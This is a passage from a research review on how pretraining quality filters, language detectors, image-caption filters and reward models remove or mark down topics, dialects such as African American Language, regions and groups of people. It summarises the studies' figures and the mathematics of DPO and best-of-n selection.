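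The filter's measured benefit depends on the test. The text Llama rates as educational suits MMLU, the broad knowledge test, quite well, and FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score by four points. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation, the score was 1.5 points lower than with no quality filter, so a developer who judged the filter by HellaSwag alone would have rejected it.

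The table of topics also does not show a large part of what the filters removed. Wettig and colleagues measured each model's perplexity, meaning how badly it predicts text, on ordinary web pages set aside for testing. Perplexity was 12.1 for the model trained without a quality filter, 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu, and 12.9 with random pages in FineWeb-Edu's category proportions. The proportions therefore account for less than a third of the rise. The rest comes from selection within categories, where the health pages that FineWeb-Edu kept, for example, differ from those it removed. This selection added little to FineWeb-Edu's average test score. It could still remove whole kinds of writing, including dialects or text from particular regions, without changing any figure in the table.

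### What the scores reward within a topic

Quality scores depend partly on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose by more than 0.4. The average went up in all 26 subject areas examined. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten pages passed the usual cut-off of 3 although their originals had scored 2 or less.

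Some of this rise may be deserved, because a rewrite can remove clutter and make an explanation easier to follow. The researchers also acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors. But the scores consistently rise, so two pages with much the same information can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off because one of them sounds like an encyclopedia.

The bias may start with the language model whose ratings the classifier was trained to reproduce. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's written criteria, with three ratings per page. The human ratings averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages is probably smaller.

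A quality classifier can also favor documents because of their length. OpenOrca, a collection of AI-written answers that some developers use as a reference corpus, contains shorter documents than the web text that Nait Saada and colleagues compared it with, so their classifier learned to give short web pages higher scores. Their first attempt to even out the lengths in the training examples didn't remove the bias, but a further adjustment did. A classifier that used KnowledgePile as its reference corpus showed no such bias. C4's word list also removed a disproportionate share of long documents, but the reason was easy to work out from the rule. To find the classifier's bias, the researchers had to suspect that length mattered and then plot it against score.

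A third feature that can raise a score is resemblance to test questions and answers. Benchmark material sometimes leaks onto the web, where crawlers pick it up. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of French and English models, describes how DCLM-fasttext ranks such text so highly that nearly all of it survives when the filter keeps only the top 5% of documents. The leaked text's share of the data then grows about 20-fold, the most that a top-5% filter can produce (100 ÷ 5 = 20). Developers choose filters by test scores, and a filter that gathers leaked test questions may raise those scores without improving the rest of the data. How much this contributed to DCLM-fasttext's results depends on how much leaked text the crawl contained. The Gaperon developers' own classifier did not noticeably favour leaked text.

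Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether the scores measure a single thing called quality. If some text is simply better to learn from, a model trained on it should predict even the worse text better than a model trained on that worse text does. This mostly held when the researchers created worse text by shuffling the tokens in documents. The pattern disappeared when they sorted web text by a quality classifier's score instead. Training on higher-scoring text did not reliably help models predict lower-scoring text, and models trained on text with middling scores often did better than those trained on text at either extreme. The researchers conclude that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

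Turki and colleagues trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic text and used it to filter French. A French model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on average than one whose filter had learned from French examples. The classifier can't have relied on French vocabulary, so it must have learned something that carries across languages. Turki and colleagues say they cannot tell whether that is clear, information-rich writing or the layout of exam questions and Wikipedia articles, which looks much the same in Swedish and French.

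### When the categories have names

Developers can also set the proportions of topics directly, using an algorithm to choose each topic's share of the data. Because the topics are named, a published table of the shares shows which ones shrank. The shares are learned in training, as a quality score is, and nobody decides in advance that sport should get 2%.

DoReMi, an influential method from 2023, trained a small model and adjusted the weight of each data source during training to protect the source on which the model did worst. It then used the average weights from the whole run. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), those weights swing widely during training and take a very long time to settle.

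RegMix replaced this single run with hundreds of small runs, each on a different random mixture, and used a regression to predict the best mixture. Olmo 3's developers searched for their mixture the same way. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe that search in *Olmix*. They recommend training at least three small models for every topic plus three more, which makes 75 for WebOrganizer's 24 topics. They fit a separate formula for each of 52 tests. They also limit how often the final mixture can repeat a page and penalise mixtures that differ greatly from the corpus's natural proportions.

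Chen and colleagues found that their method worked better for mixing topics when many of the small models trained without some of the topics. They suggest that this is because the best mixtures leave out a few topics that contribute little, such as adult content. When they instead mixed whole sources that people had already carefully selected, the method worked better if every run included every source.

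The weights depend heavily on which test the mixture is tuned for. When Wettig and colleagues used a version of RegMix to tune for MMLU, sport fell from 7.3% of the text to 0.1%. Tuning for HellaSwag instead raised it to 12.3%, and tuning for both gave 4.5%. Science and technology rose from 4.1% to 26.3% for MMLU and fell to 2.3% for HellaSwag. Sport was nearly removed because the mixture was optimised for MMLU alone, and a developer who saw this in the table could change the target or set a minimum.

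In the same table, FineWeb-Edu's mixture resembles the one tuned for MMLU, with almost the same share of health, but it has only 1.6% entertainment, compared with 6.2% in the MMLU mixture. This casts doubt on the possible defence that nearly all entertainment had to be removed from FineWeb-Edu for models to do well on MMLU, though Wettig and colleagues caution that the tuned mixtures are predictions from small models and contain some noise.

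The newest method, from *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, October 2026), makes the weights easier to interpret and the exclusions more absolute. It trains small models on extreme mixtures, in which nearly every topic is either absent or at its maximum. In the main experiments, which use 24 topics, the maximum is about six times the topic's natural share, the highest possible without repeating pages. Because the topics vary so sharply from run to run, a simple linear formula can separate their effects. The formula gives each topic k a value β_k, which measures how much the topic helps on the chosen test compared with the average topic.

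In one version of the method, topic k gets a share of the final data only if β_k is positive. That share is β_k / ω or the topic's maximum, whichever is smaller, and the constant ω makes the shares add up to 100%. Because β_k is measured relative to the average, a topic that is less helpful than average gets no share, even if a model would learn something useful from it.

When Baniecki and colleagues tuned this version for HellaSwag, only 8 of the 24 topics kept any weight: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, adult content, social life, fashion and beauty, games, and industrial subjects. The other 16, including science, politics, religion and sport, dropped to zero. The resulting model scored 56.8% on HellaSwag, compared with 54.3% for the natural proportions. A simpler version that kept only the first four topics also scored 54.3%, no better than the natural proportions.

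Sport's weight fell to zero here, although the RegMix mixture that Wettig and colleagues tuned for the same test on essentially the same corpus had raised it by two-thirds. In Baniecki and colleagues' comparison, their model beat a RegMix model by only half a point, and they trained just one model per mixture. Quite different mixtures can evidently produce similar scores, so although a published weight of zero clearly shows that a topic was removed, it is weak evidence that removing it was necessary.

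Named weights also show losses only in the categories on the list. WebOrganizer puts mathematics under science and technology and has no category for dialect, so a table of its topics would not show a loss of either. A longer list would include rare categories with too little text to estimate their value. For their most detailed experiments, Baniecki and colleagues used WebOrganizer's 576 pairs of topic and format, but before training any models they dropped the 288 smallest pairs, which held 6% of the text and so never received an explicit weight.

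## Whose language and which places do the scores remove?

Sorting pages by topic shows how a filter treats sport or science, but not how it treats rural writers or English written in Malaysia, because web pages rarely record who wrote them or where. Researchers have had to work this out indirectly, from a school's ZIP code, a site's "about" page, a text's vocabulary or the faces in a photograph. Three of the four main studies date from before 2025 and tested filters from the time of GPT-3, Gopher and LLaMA. Many newer filters still score pages by their similarity to chosen examples, but the examples have changed, so the older results may not apply to them.

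### Urban and rural schools

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested whether GPT-3's filter treated writers differently. They needed the same kind of text from many places, so they collected 910,000 high-school newspaper articles that 1,410 US schools published between 2010 and 2019. They used each school's ZIP code to find census figures for its neighbourhood. They rebuilt the filter from its published description by training a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of the web. The classifier labelled 92% of its test text correctly.

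They then averaged each school's scores, which run from 0 to 100%, and used a regression to estimate each feature's effect with the others held constant.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| County entirely urban instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| Ten percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
| House prices twice as high | +1.0 |
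| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Most of these effects are small, but they add up. For example, one school might have 2,000 students in an urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical house costs $800,000, while another has 250 students in a rural county where those figures are 20% and $100,000. The urban school's articles would score about 14 points higher.

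All the measures together account for only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural school papers presumably outscore urban ones. The sample covers only schools that used one website template, and probably misses the poorest and richest schools. A low score also didn't always mean removal, because GPT-3's filter kept some low-scoring pages at random.

Part of the gap may come from what students write about. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, Gururangan and colleagues found that articles about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower, and articles twice as long scored 9 points higher. If urban students write more about national politics and rural students more about school events, their papers would score differently even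 if the students wrote in the same style. The main regression on schools has no variable for topic, so it can't rule this out.

A defender of the filter could also reply that well-funded schools produce better writing, and that a quality filter should score it higher. Gururangan and colleagues tested this defence by comparing the filter's scores with human judgements of quality. They scored about 17,600 news articles and found no significant difference between outlets with good and poor records for accuracy. They also scored 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students. The correlation between the examiners' marks and the filter's scores was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The exam question affected the scores far more. Among essays with the same mark, those about whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 69 points higher than those about whether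 to travel in a group, a question that tends to prompt personal stories.

In the last comparison, which used Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction, novels and even amateur fan fiction. The researchers acknowledge that exams and prizes have biases of their own. This filter's scores are poor evidence that the urban newspapers are better written, though they may well be.

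### Shops, sopranos and home inspectors

*AboutMe* covers a much wider range of writers. Lucy and colleagues found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used it to identify each site's topic, its country and, for personal sites, its owner's occupation. They then ran ten filters on another random page from each site. Five scored quality by similarity to a reference corpus, four detected English, and one applied Gopher's written rules.

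Gopher's rules removed 47% of pages from fashion sites, 42% from furniture and jewellery sites and 40% from online shops, compared with 19% from law firms' sites. Fashion pages were therefore kept at 0.65 times the rate of legal pages (53% ÷ 81%). C4's word list produced much the same ratio for AAL, though losing product listings probably matters much less. Gopher's length rule is the main cause of the difference between fashion and law. A third of the fashion pages failed it, nearly always for being too short, compared with 13% of the legal ones. Lucy and colleagues read some of the pages that filters often removed and found lists of product names and specifications. These had probably sat beside pictures, which a text-only pipeline discards before removing the page for having too little text.

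Developers set different cut-offs for learned scores, so Lucy and colleagues tried both removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and keeping only the highest-scoring 10%. The table gives the occupations that four quality classifiers affected most. If the classifiers scored all occupations alike, every figure would be about 10%.

| Reference corpus (a model that used a similar one) | Most often removed with the bottom 10% | Most often kept in the top 10% |
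| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (GPT-3) | home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% | correspondents 38%, game developers 37% |
| Pages linked from Reddit (models trained on the Pile) | home inspectors 31%, residential property specialists 27% | game developers 43%, game designers 39% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites (LLaMA) | quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% | correspondents 32%, mayors 30% |
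| Wikipedia alone (part of PaLM's) | wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% | laureates 35%, sopranos 33% |

These preferences mostly follow from the reference corpora. Reddit users link to a lot of material about games and software, while Wikipedia has many articles about opera singers and few about inspecting houses. The Wikipedia classifier also removed about 20% of the sites whose owners call themselves "momma" or "mama". Its designers probably had no opinion about mothers' websites, but Wikipedia contains little writing like them.

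Occupations with more social prestige tended to score higher with all five quality filters. The correlations were weak, at 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in scores between occupations. Salary was not significantly related to the scores of the four classifiers in the table.

Lucy and colleagues found that individuals' pages generally fared better than organisations'. They had expected the opposite, since organisations can pay for professional writing and editing. Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The GPT-3 replica placed 15% of individuals' pages in the top tenth, compared with 8% of organisations'. The gap is partly due to commercial topics, because organisations run most of the shops and company sites that score badly. But among sites on the same topic, individuals still usually scored higher with every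 learned filter except the one based on Wikipedia's citations. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive.

This result suggests that quality filters don't always favour whoever has the most resources. It doesn't contradict the school newspapers study, because a personal website and an underfunded school newspaper have little in common.

### English from Asia

Lucy and colleagues found that language detection, which developers usually treat as a technical step, affects some places much more than others. At the cut-off they tested, the detector used for the Pile corpus (CLD2) was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site in Eastern Asia as one from a site in Northern Europe.

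Subject matter accounts for part of the difference. About 29% of the Eastern Asian sites are about industrial equipment, a topic to which detectors give low scores wherever the site is. But when Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent with all four detectors.

Some of the paragraphs that detectors had labelled as not English were in fact English text full of unfamiliar names of people, products or places. Others were in Chinese, Spanish or Polish, on pages that also contained English. A detector that labels a whole page at once can't separate the English half of a bilingual page from the rest, so a company in Taiwan that adds a Chinese translation to its English site may have both versions excluded.

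The true losses are probably larger than these comparisons suggest. Lucy and colleagues collected only pages that another detector, fastText, had scored as more likely English than not, so English pages that scored lower are missing from the sample.

Some quality filters have much the same effect as a language detector. One method trains a small language model on Wikipedia and drops pages with high perplexity, meaning pages the model predicts badly. Its ranking of topics correlated closely with fastText's (0.86), but much less with that of an ordinary classifier also trained on Wikipedia (0.38). Two developers could therefore both say they had filtered for likeness to Wikipedia, yet have removed quite different pages. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* warns that the perplexity method can remove minority dialects if the small model was trained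 on too narrow a corpus. That seems likely for AAL, which language models generally predict less well than Mainstream English.

Lucy and colleagues also checked whether filters favour richer countries, and found no significant relationship. Three filters at first seemed to show a weak one, but it disappeared when the researchers left out China, which has a huge economy and low scores. However, they measured wealth by each country's total economic output rather than output per person, so India counts as richer than Norway. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether filters disadvantage people in poor countries.

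### Topic or place?

Lucy and colleagues ran one regression for each of the nine learned filters to separate the effects of topic and place. Each regression predicts a page's score from its topic, continent and length, whether an individual or an organisation runs the site, and whether the site comes from one of five "core" English-speaking countries, such as the United States or Australia. They put every filter's scores on a common scale, measured in standard deviations.

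Their coefficients give the two gaps in this table. The first gap is between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 50 topics. The second is between a page from Asia and a page from the United States or Canada with the same topic, length and type of owner. A minus sign means that the Asian page scores lower.

| Filter | Gap between highest and lowest topic | Asia compared with US or Canada |
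| --- | --- | --- |
| *Quality* | | |
| GPT-3 replica | 0.98 | +0.06 |
| Reddit links | 1.16 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia citations | 1.04 | +0.03 |
| Wikipedia classifier | 0.67 | +0.16 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| *English detection* | | |
| fastText | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| CLD2 | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| CLD3 | 0.26 | −0.22 |
| langdetect | 0.11 | −0.10 |

The four quality classifiers respond strongly to topic and hardly at all to whether a page comes from Asia or North America. The Wikipedia classifier scores the Asian page somewhat higher, while all four language detectors, and the perplexity filter that behaves like one, score it lower. In this sample, then, Asian English is removed mostly by language detection, often before a quality filter has scored the page. Changing the quality filter's reference corpus would therefore recover few of those pages.

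The comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of topic, because it sets the two most extreme of 50 topics against a single pair of places. In the regressions, topic, place and the other variables together explain only 1% to 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the filter.

The regressions don't measure dialect. A page from India might score low because of Indian English grammar, its place names or a paragraph in Hindi, and the regressions would attribute all three to Asia. They can separate topic from place but not from dialect. The school newspaper data has the same gap, since the researchers recorded where students lived but not which variety of English they wrote.

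### How filters score African American Language

Deas and colleagues used a dialect detector to find documents in African American Language (AAL) and in Mainstream English, then ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on both. The documents came from RedPajama-v2, a huge corpus that its makers had filtered only lightly so that others could test filters on it. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave AAL lower average scores than Mainstream English.

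They also counted AAL in 12 corpora. The table gives the share of documents that the detector labelled as AAL in six of them.

| Corpus | Share labelled AAL |
| --- | --- |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2's figure is imprecise, with a range of about 0.09% to 0.27%. Even so, AAL is at least 100 times as common there as in FineWeb-Edu, which has nine such documents per million. These corpora differ in many ways besides their quality filters, including the crawls they draw on and how they remove duplicates.

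FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu make a fairer comparison, because FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that its educational classifier kept. Dividing the AAL share after filtering by the share before gives a retention ratio of about 0.03, so a document that the detector labelled as AAL was about a thirtieth as likely to survive as the average document. In the WebOrganizer experiment, the same classifier had a retention ratio of 0.2 for entertainment, so the AAL documents survived much less often than they would have if they had been typical entertainment pages.

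Dialect may not be the main reason for this very large difference. The three AAL speakers who checked the detector's choices in C4 often disagreed with it, most often where its confidence was highest. They found AAL in 45% of the texts in the lowest confidence band they checked and in only 23% of those in the highest.

The test of 16 filters used only documents that the detector labelled as AAL with at least 80% confidence. In C4, about 30% of such documents had recognisable features of AAL. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, about 70% of the "AAL" documents in the test contained no AAL that a speaker would notice. Some of the 13 filters may have responded mainly to lists of search terms and artists' names, like those in C4, which a reasonable quality filter should mark down.

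Length could also explain some of the result. The AAL documents were about a third shorter on average than the Mainstream English ones, and nearly all the filters that Lucy and colleagues tested gave longer pages higher scores. In the school newspapers, a length difference of that size corresponded to a difference of between 5 and 6 points. Subject matter may also have affected the scores, sometimes in AAL's favour. Two of the three filters that did not favour Mainstream English had Wikipedia in their reference corpus, and in *AboutMe*, the Wikipedia classifier put 21% of pages from music sites in its top tenth. If many of the supposed AAL documents are about hip hop, these two filters may have favoured them because they are about music.

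Deas and colleagues ran a second experiment that avoids the unreliable detector for one kind of text. They applied the same filters to transcripts of real conversations with AAL speakers, hip hop lyrics, and tweets whose vocabulary resembled AAL. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the conversations the highest scores, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. The conversational turns averaged about 60 words and the lyrics more than 400, so length can't explain the conversations' higher scores. The filters evidently respond to genre within a single dialect. But the experiment had no matching transcripts of Mainstream English speakers, so it can't show how much AAL itself lowers a text's score.

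It also points to a problem that changing the filters wouldn't solve. The conversations score fairly well, but transcripts like these are rare on the web, and much of the AAL a crawler can find is lyrics and social media posts. In the filtered version of C4, the three reviewers thought that 51% of the texts with AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies using AAL-like slang in advertisements. A developer who relaxed the filters would therefore recover some real AAL along with a good deal of imitation.

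Most filters score AAL-labelled text lower, and the final corpora contain very little of it. The evidence for a dialect effect is therefore consistent in direction, but it is weak on the size of the effect because no figure here separates the effect of grammar from the effects of length, genre and subject.

### Photographs and their captions

Developers also use scores to filter the pictures and captions that train models to handle images. A common method uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image and a caption into lists of numbers that are similar when the two match. The developer calculates this similarity for each pair and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. The score is meant to measure whether the caption describes the picture, and the criterion does not refer to any group of people.

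Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined this filter on 12.8 million image–caption pairs from DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting training data. They found that the filter excluded pairs associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. An audit that compared only men with women could miss the age pattern, because it runs in opposite directions for the two sexes.

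Some of the groups that the filter excluded most were already scarce in the unfiltered data. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification" because filtering removes a larger share from a group that had less data to begin with.

Pairs from outside the West also passed less often. Language seems to explain part of this regional gap, as it does in *AboutMe*. CLIP learned mostly from English captions and scores pairs in other languages lower, and when Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap shrank but did not vanish. The rest could come from unfamiliar scenes and objects in the photographs, or from differences in the English that people use to describe them.

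The results by identity depend on other software that guesses age and gender from faces, and on searches for identity terms in captions. Neither method identifies who took the photographs or wrote the captions. A caption about a lesbian couple may come from the couple, a news agency or a pornography site, and a filter could reasonably treat these sources differently.

### What a model loses

None of the three studies of text went on to train a model, so they show what filters remove but not how much the removal matters. Both Gururangan and colleagues and Lucy and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Leo Gao, in which overly strict filtering with this kind of classifier made models worse at various tasks. Gao didn't trace any of that decline to the loss of a particular group's writing.

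Other experiments make it plausible that removing text in a dialect weakens a model's ability to handle that dialect. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection became worse at predicting ordinary web pages, and filters designed to remove medicine and hazardous biology lowered test scores on those subjects to about the level of guessing. These experiments don't show how much AAL or Malaysian English text a model needs, though, because a dialect shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with the standard variety, while many medical facts appear only in medical text.

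*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) traces a leaning towards American English from the pretraining data through later training data and into the text that models produce. It also examines tokenisation, the step that splits words into the pieces a model processes. A leaning at every stage fits the idea that early choices about data shape models' output. But this pattern doesn't show how much of the leaning comes from filters, since Americans write a large share of the English web and a model trained on unfiltered text would probably lean the same way.

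Exclusion also does not always harm the people left out. Lucy and colleagues point out that some site owners would rather keep their writing out of training sets. Deas and colleagues note that gathering more AAL text without speakers' consent could invade their privacy or teach models a caricature of AAL. They also cite 2025 research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in Mainstream English. Those users would still need the chatbot to understand AAL, so a developer could have good reason to keep AAL in the training data even if the finished model rarely writes in it.

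## Do reward models mark down dialects and viewpoints?

A chatbot trained on plenty of African American Language (AAL) may still never write it, because later training pushes the chatbot towards answers that a reward model scores highly. This exclusion is implicit when nobody has named the dialect or opinion that scores low, and quite small differences in score can cause it.

### From a small gap to a rare answer

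Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard mathematics. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, and let π_ref(y|x) be the same probability before this stage of training. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against the reward. Developers include this penalty partly because a reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike the text it learned from. The best possible solution is

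π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where r(x,y) is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers, a and b:

π(a|x) / π(b|x) = π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) × exp((r(x,a) − r(x,b)) / β)

Suppose a chatbot can phrase an answer in AAL or in Mainstream English, and the reward model scores the AAL version 0.2 lower. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the AAL version by exp(−2), or about 0.14. The table gives the result for three values of β.

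| β | Odds of the AAL answer multiplied by | AAL share if it started at 50% | AAL share if it started at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model to turn preferences into rewards. In this model, a reward gap of 0.2 means raters choose the mainstream answer 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, training turns that 55% to 45% split into 88% to 12%.

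Only the gap divided by β matters, so a reported gap is of little use for predicting how the finished chatbot will behave unless β is also known. The formula gives the best possible solution, which real training only approximates.

Some developers use a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work through the case of two equally likely answers. The system returns the lower-scoring one only if the chatbot writes it all n times, which has a probability of 1/2^n, or 6% for n = 4 and about 1 in 65,000 for n = 16. These probabilities are the same whether the gap between the two rewards is 0.001 or 10.

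Real answers differ in more than dialect, so a good AAL answer can still get a higher reward than a poor mainstream one. If no two answers have the same reward, best-of-n makes an answer at reward percentile y (from 0 to 1) about n × y^(n−1) times as likely. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses this formula to compare the two methods. With n = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, and one at the median about 2,000 times less likely.

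The bell-curve example for quality filters also applies to reward models. If a rare kind of answer scores half a standard deviation below average, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers (best-of-16) reduces its share to about 38% of what it was. A quality filter that keeps the top 10% of pages has almost the same effect.

### Answers written in AAL

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 openly available reward models on African American Language (AAL). The researchers took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers from Mainstream English into AAL with software that applies ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

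To measure accuracy, they kept the prompt and both answers in one dialect and checked whether the better answer scored higher. All 17 models did worse in AAL, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Because both answers were in AAL, the drop means that the models are worse at telling good AAL answers from bad ones, not that they prefer one dialect over the other.

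On the iPhone question, one model correctly scored a refusal higher in Mainstream English, but in AAL it scored the answer that gave out a PIN higher. That model's overall accuracy fell by only one point, so the example is alarming but not typical of its behavior. Mire and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of AAL in the preference data may partly explain the general drop in accuracy.

They then compared the scores of the same answer in both dialects. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher on average, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.44 to 1.03. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

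The result was very different for 2,365 human-written pairs, most of them AAL tweets with mainstream rewrites. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the AAL versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The largest effect, 0.65, favoured AAL.

The models may have been marking down awkward text. Linguistics students who speak AAL rated the output of the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The human-written pairs have a different weakness. They came without prompts and look little like the chatbot answers that reward models learn to score. The evidence for a penalty is therefore strong for AAL that software produced but weak for AAL that people wrote.

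A chatbot might reasonably reply in Mainstream English to someone who writes in it, so Mire and colleagues also checked whether the higher scores for mainstream answers depended on the user's dialect. The average effect in favour of a mainstream answer was only slightly larger when the prompt was mainstream (0.62) than when it was in AAL (0.57). The formula compares two answers to one prompt in the same way, so training on these scores would push a chatbot towards Mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in. Some AAL speakers prefer replies in Mainstream English, but the others would have little chance of getting a reply in AAL. These results also come from the software translations, so real AAL prompts and answers might produce a smaller effect.

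### Questions written in AAL

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. It used about 1,200 problems from ReDial, a reasoning benchmark in which AAL speakers rewrote Mainstream English problems in AAL. Ten open reward models scored each correct answer twice, once after the mainstream question and once after the AAL one. A reward model that responded only to meaning would give the answer the same score both times.

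Eight of the ten had a statistically significant gap. Five of these gave higher scores after mainstream questions and three after AAL questions. One of the eight only just passed the test for significance and would probably have failed a correction for testing ten models. The direction also depended on the subject:

| Type of problem | Average score after the mainstream question minus score after the AAL question |
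| --- | --- |
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All these effects were small, with Cohen's d no higher than 0.25. The averages are also hard to interpret because each reward model has its own scale. In another of Elle's tests, the standard deviation of scores ranged from 0.06 for one model to 3.97 for another, so a few models can dominate an average. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing raw gaps only within a model.

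Elle also scored words and word fragments on their own, as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Some, such as "wanna" and "lil", occurred only in dialect texts, and others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", only in mainstream texts. The dialect items scored 0.55 higher on average across five dialects, and 0.50 higher for AAL alone. A reward model can therefore favour AAL words in isolation and still give lower scores to conversations that contain them. However, the two sets of words also differ in meaning, and "lil" may be a less odd answer than "regardless". A blocklist like C4's treats a word the same way wherever it occurs, but a reward model's scores for single words are a poor guide to how it will score whole texts.

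In ordinary reward training, a gap of this kind can cancel out, so it need not lead chatbots to give AAL speakers worse answers about algorithms. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. The addition multiplies exp(r/β) for every answer by the same factor as Z(x), so the factor cancels. If every answer to an AAL question lost 0.43, the trained chatbot would answer the same way as without the penalty. Best-of-n would also return the same answer, because the ranking would not change.

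Elle scored only the correct answer to each question, so the study doesn't show whether incorrect answers' scores fall by the same amount. If they fall by less, some incorrect answers could outscore the correct one. The accuracy drop that Mire and colleagues found suggests that AAL sometimes changes the ranking, although they changed the dialect of the answers as well as the questions.

The gap matters much more when a developer compares scores across questions, for example by scoring a large collection of conversations and training only on the best. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and AAL conversations score a quarter of a standard deviation below average. A filter that keeps the top 10% of all conversations would keep 6.3% of the AAL ones, or 0.63 times the overall rate. C4's word list kept AAL text at about 0.62 times the rate for Mainstream English.

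If the direction of the bias depends on the subject, as it did in Elle's test, the same filter could remove AAL conversations about programming and favour those about planning. An overall average might then show no bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found this kind of cancellation in other social preferences. Leading reward models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but favour those about gender and occupation, so their average bias was close to zero.

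### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining affects the final odds in two ways. It largely determines π_ref, the chatbot's starting probabilities. It also shapes the reward model, which developers usually build from a pretrained language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number.

Elle measured how well nine base models, which had only been pretrained, predicted the two versions of the ReDial problems. Their average loss was about 0.56 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) per token higher on the AAL version, so they gave a typical AAL token about 57% of the probability they gave a typical mainstream one (exp(−0.56) ≈ 0.57).

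This difference compounds with every token. At the average rate, a particular 20-token sentence in AAL would be about 70,000 times less likely than a comparable mainstream one. The reward gap in the earlier example made the AAL answer only about seven times less likely. The measurements come from exam-style questions, and a chatbot may adapt in a real conversation with an AAL speaker. Still, removing a dialect penalty from the reward model may not be enough to make a chatbot write AAL, because AAL could be so unlikely to begin with.

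The study also compared gradients, the changes to a model's parameters that training on a text would produce. The gradients for the AAL and mainstream versions of a problem had an average similarity of 0.35, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated mainstream problems. The unrelated problems shared a benchmark and format, which may have raised their similarity. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters from a mainstream problem changed the gradient about as much as rewriting it in AAL.

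Quality filters that remove AAL from pretraining data could be part of the cause. But Elle didn't train any models, so the study can't separate the effect of filtering from that of AAL's scarcity on the web.

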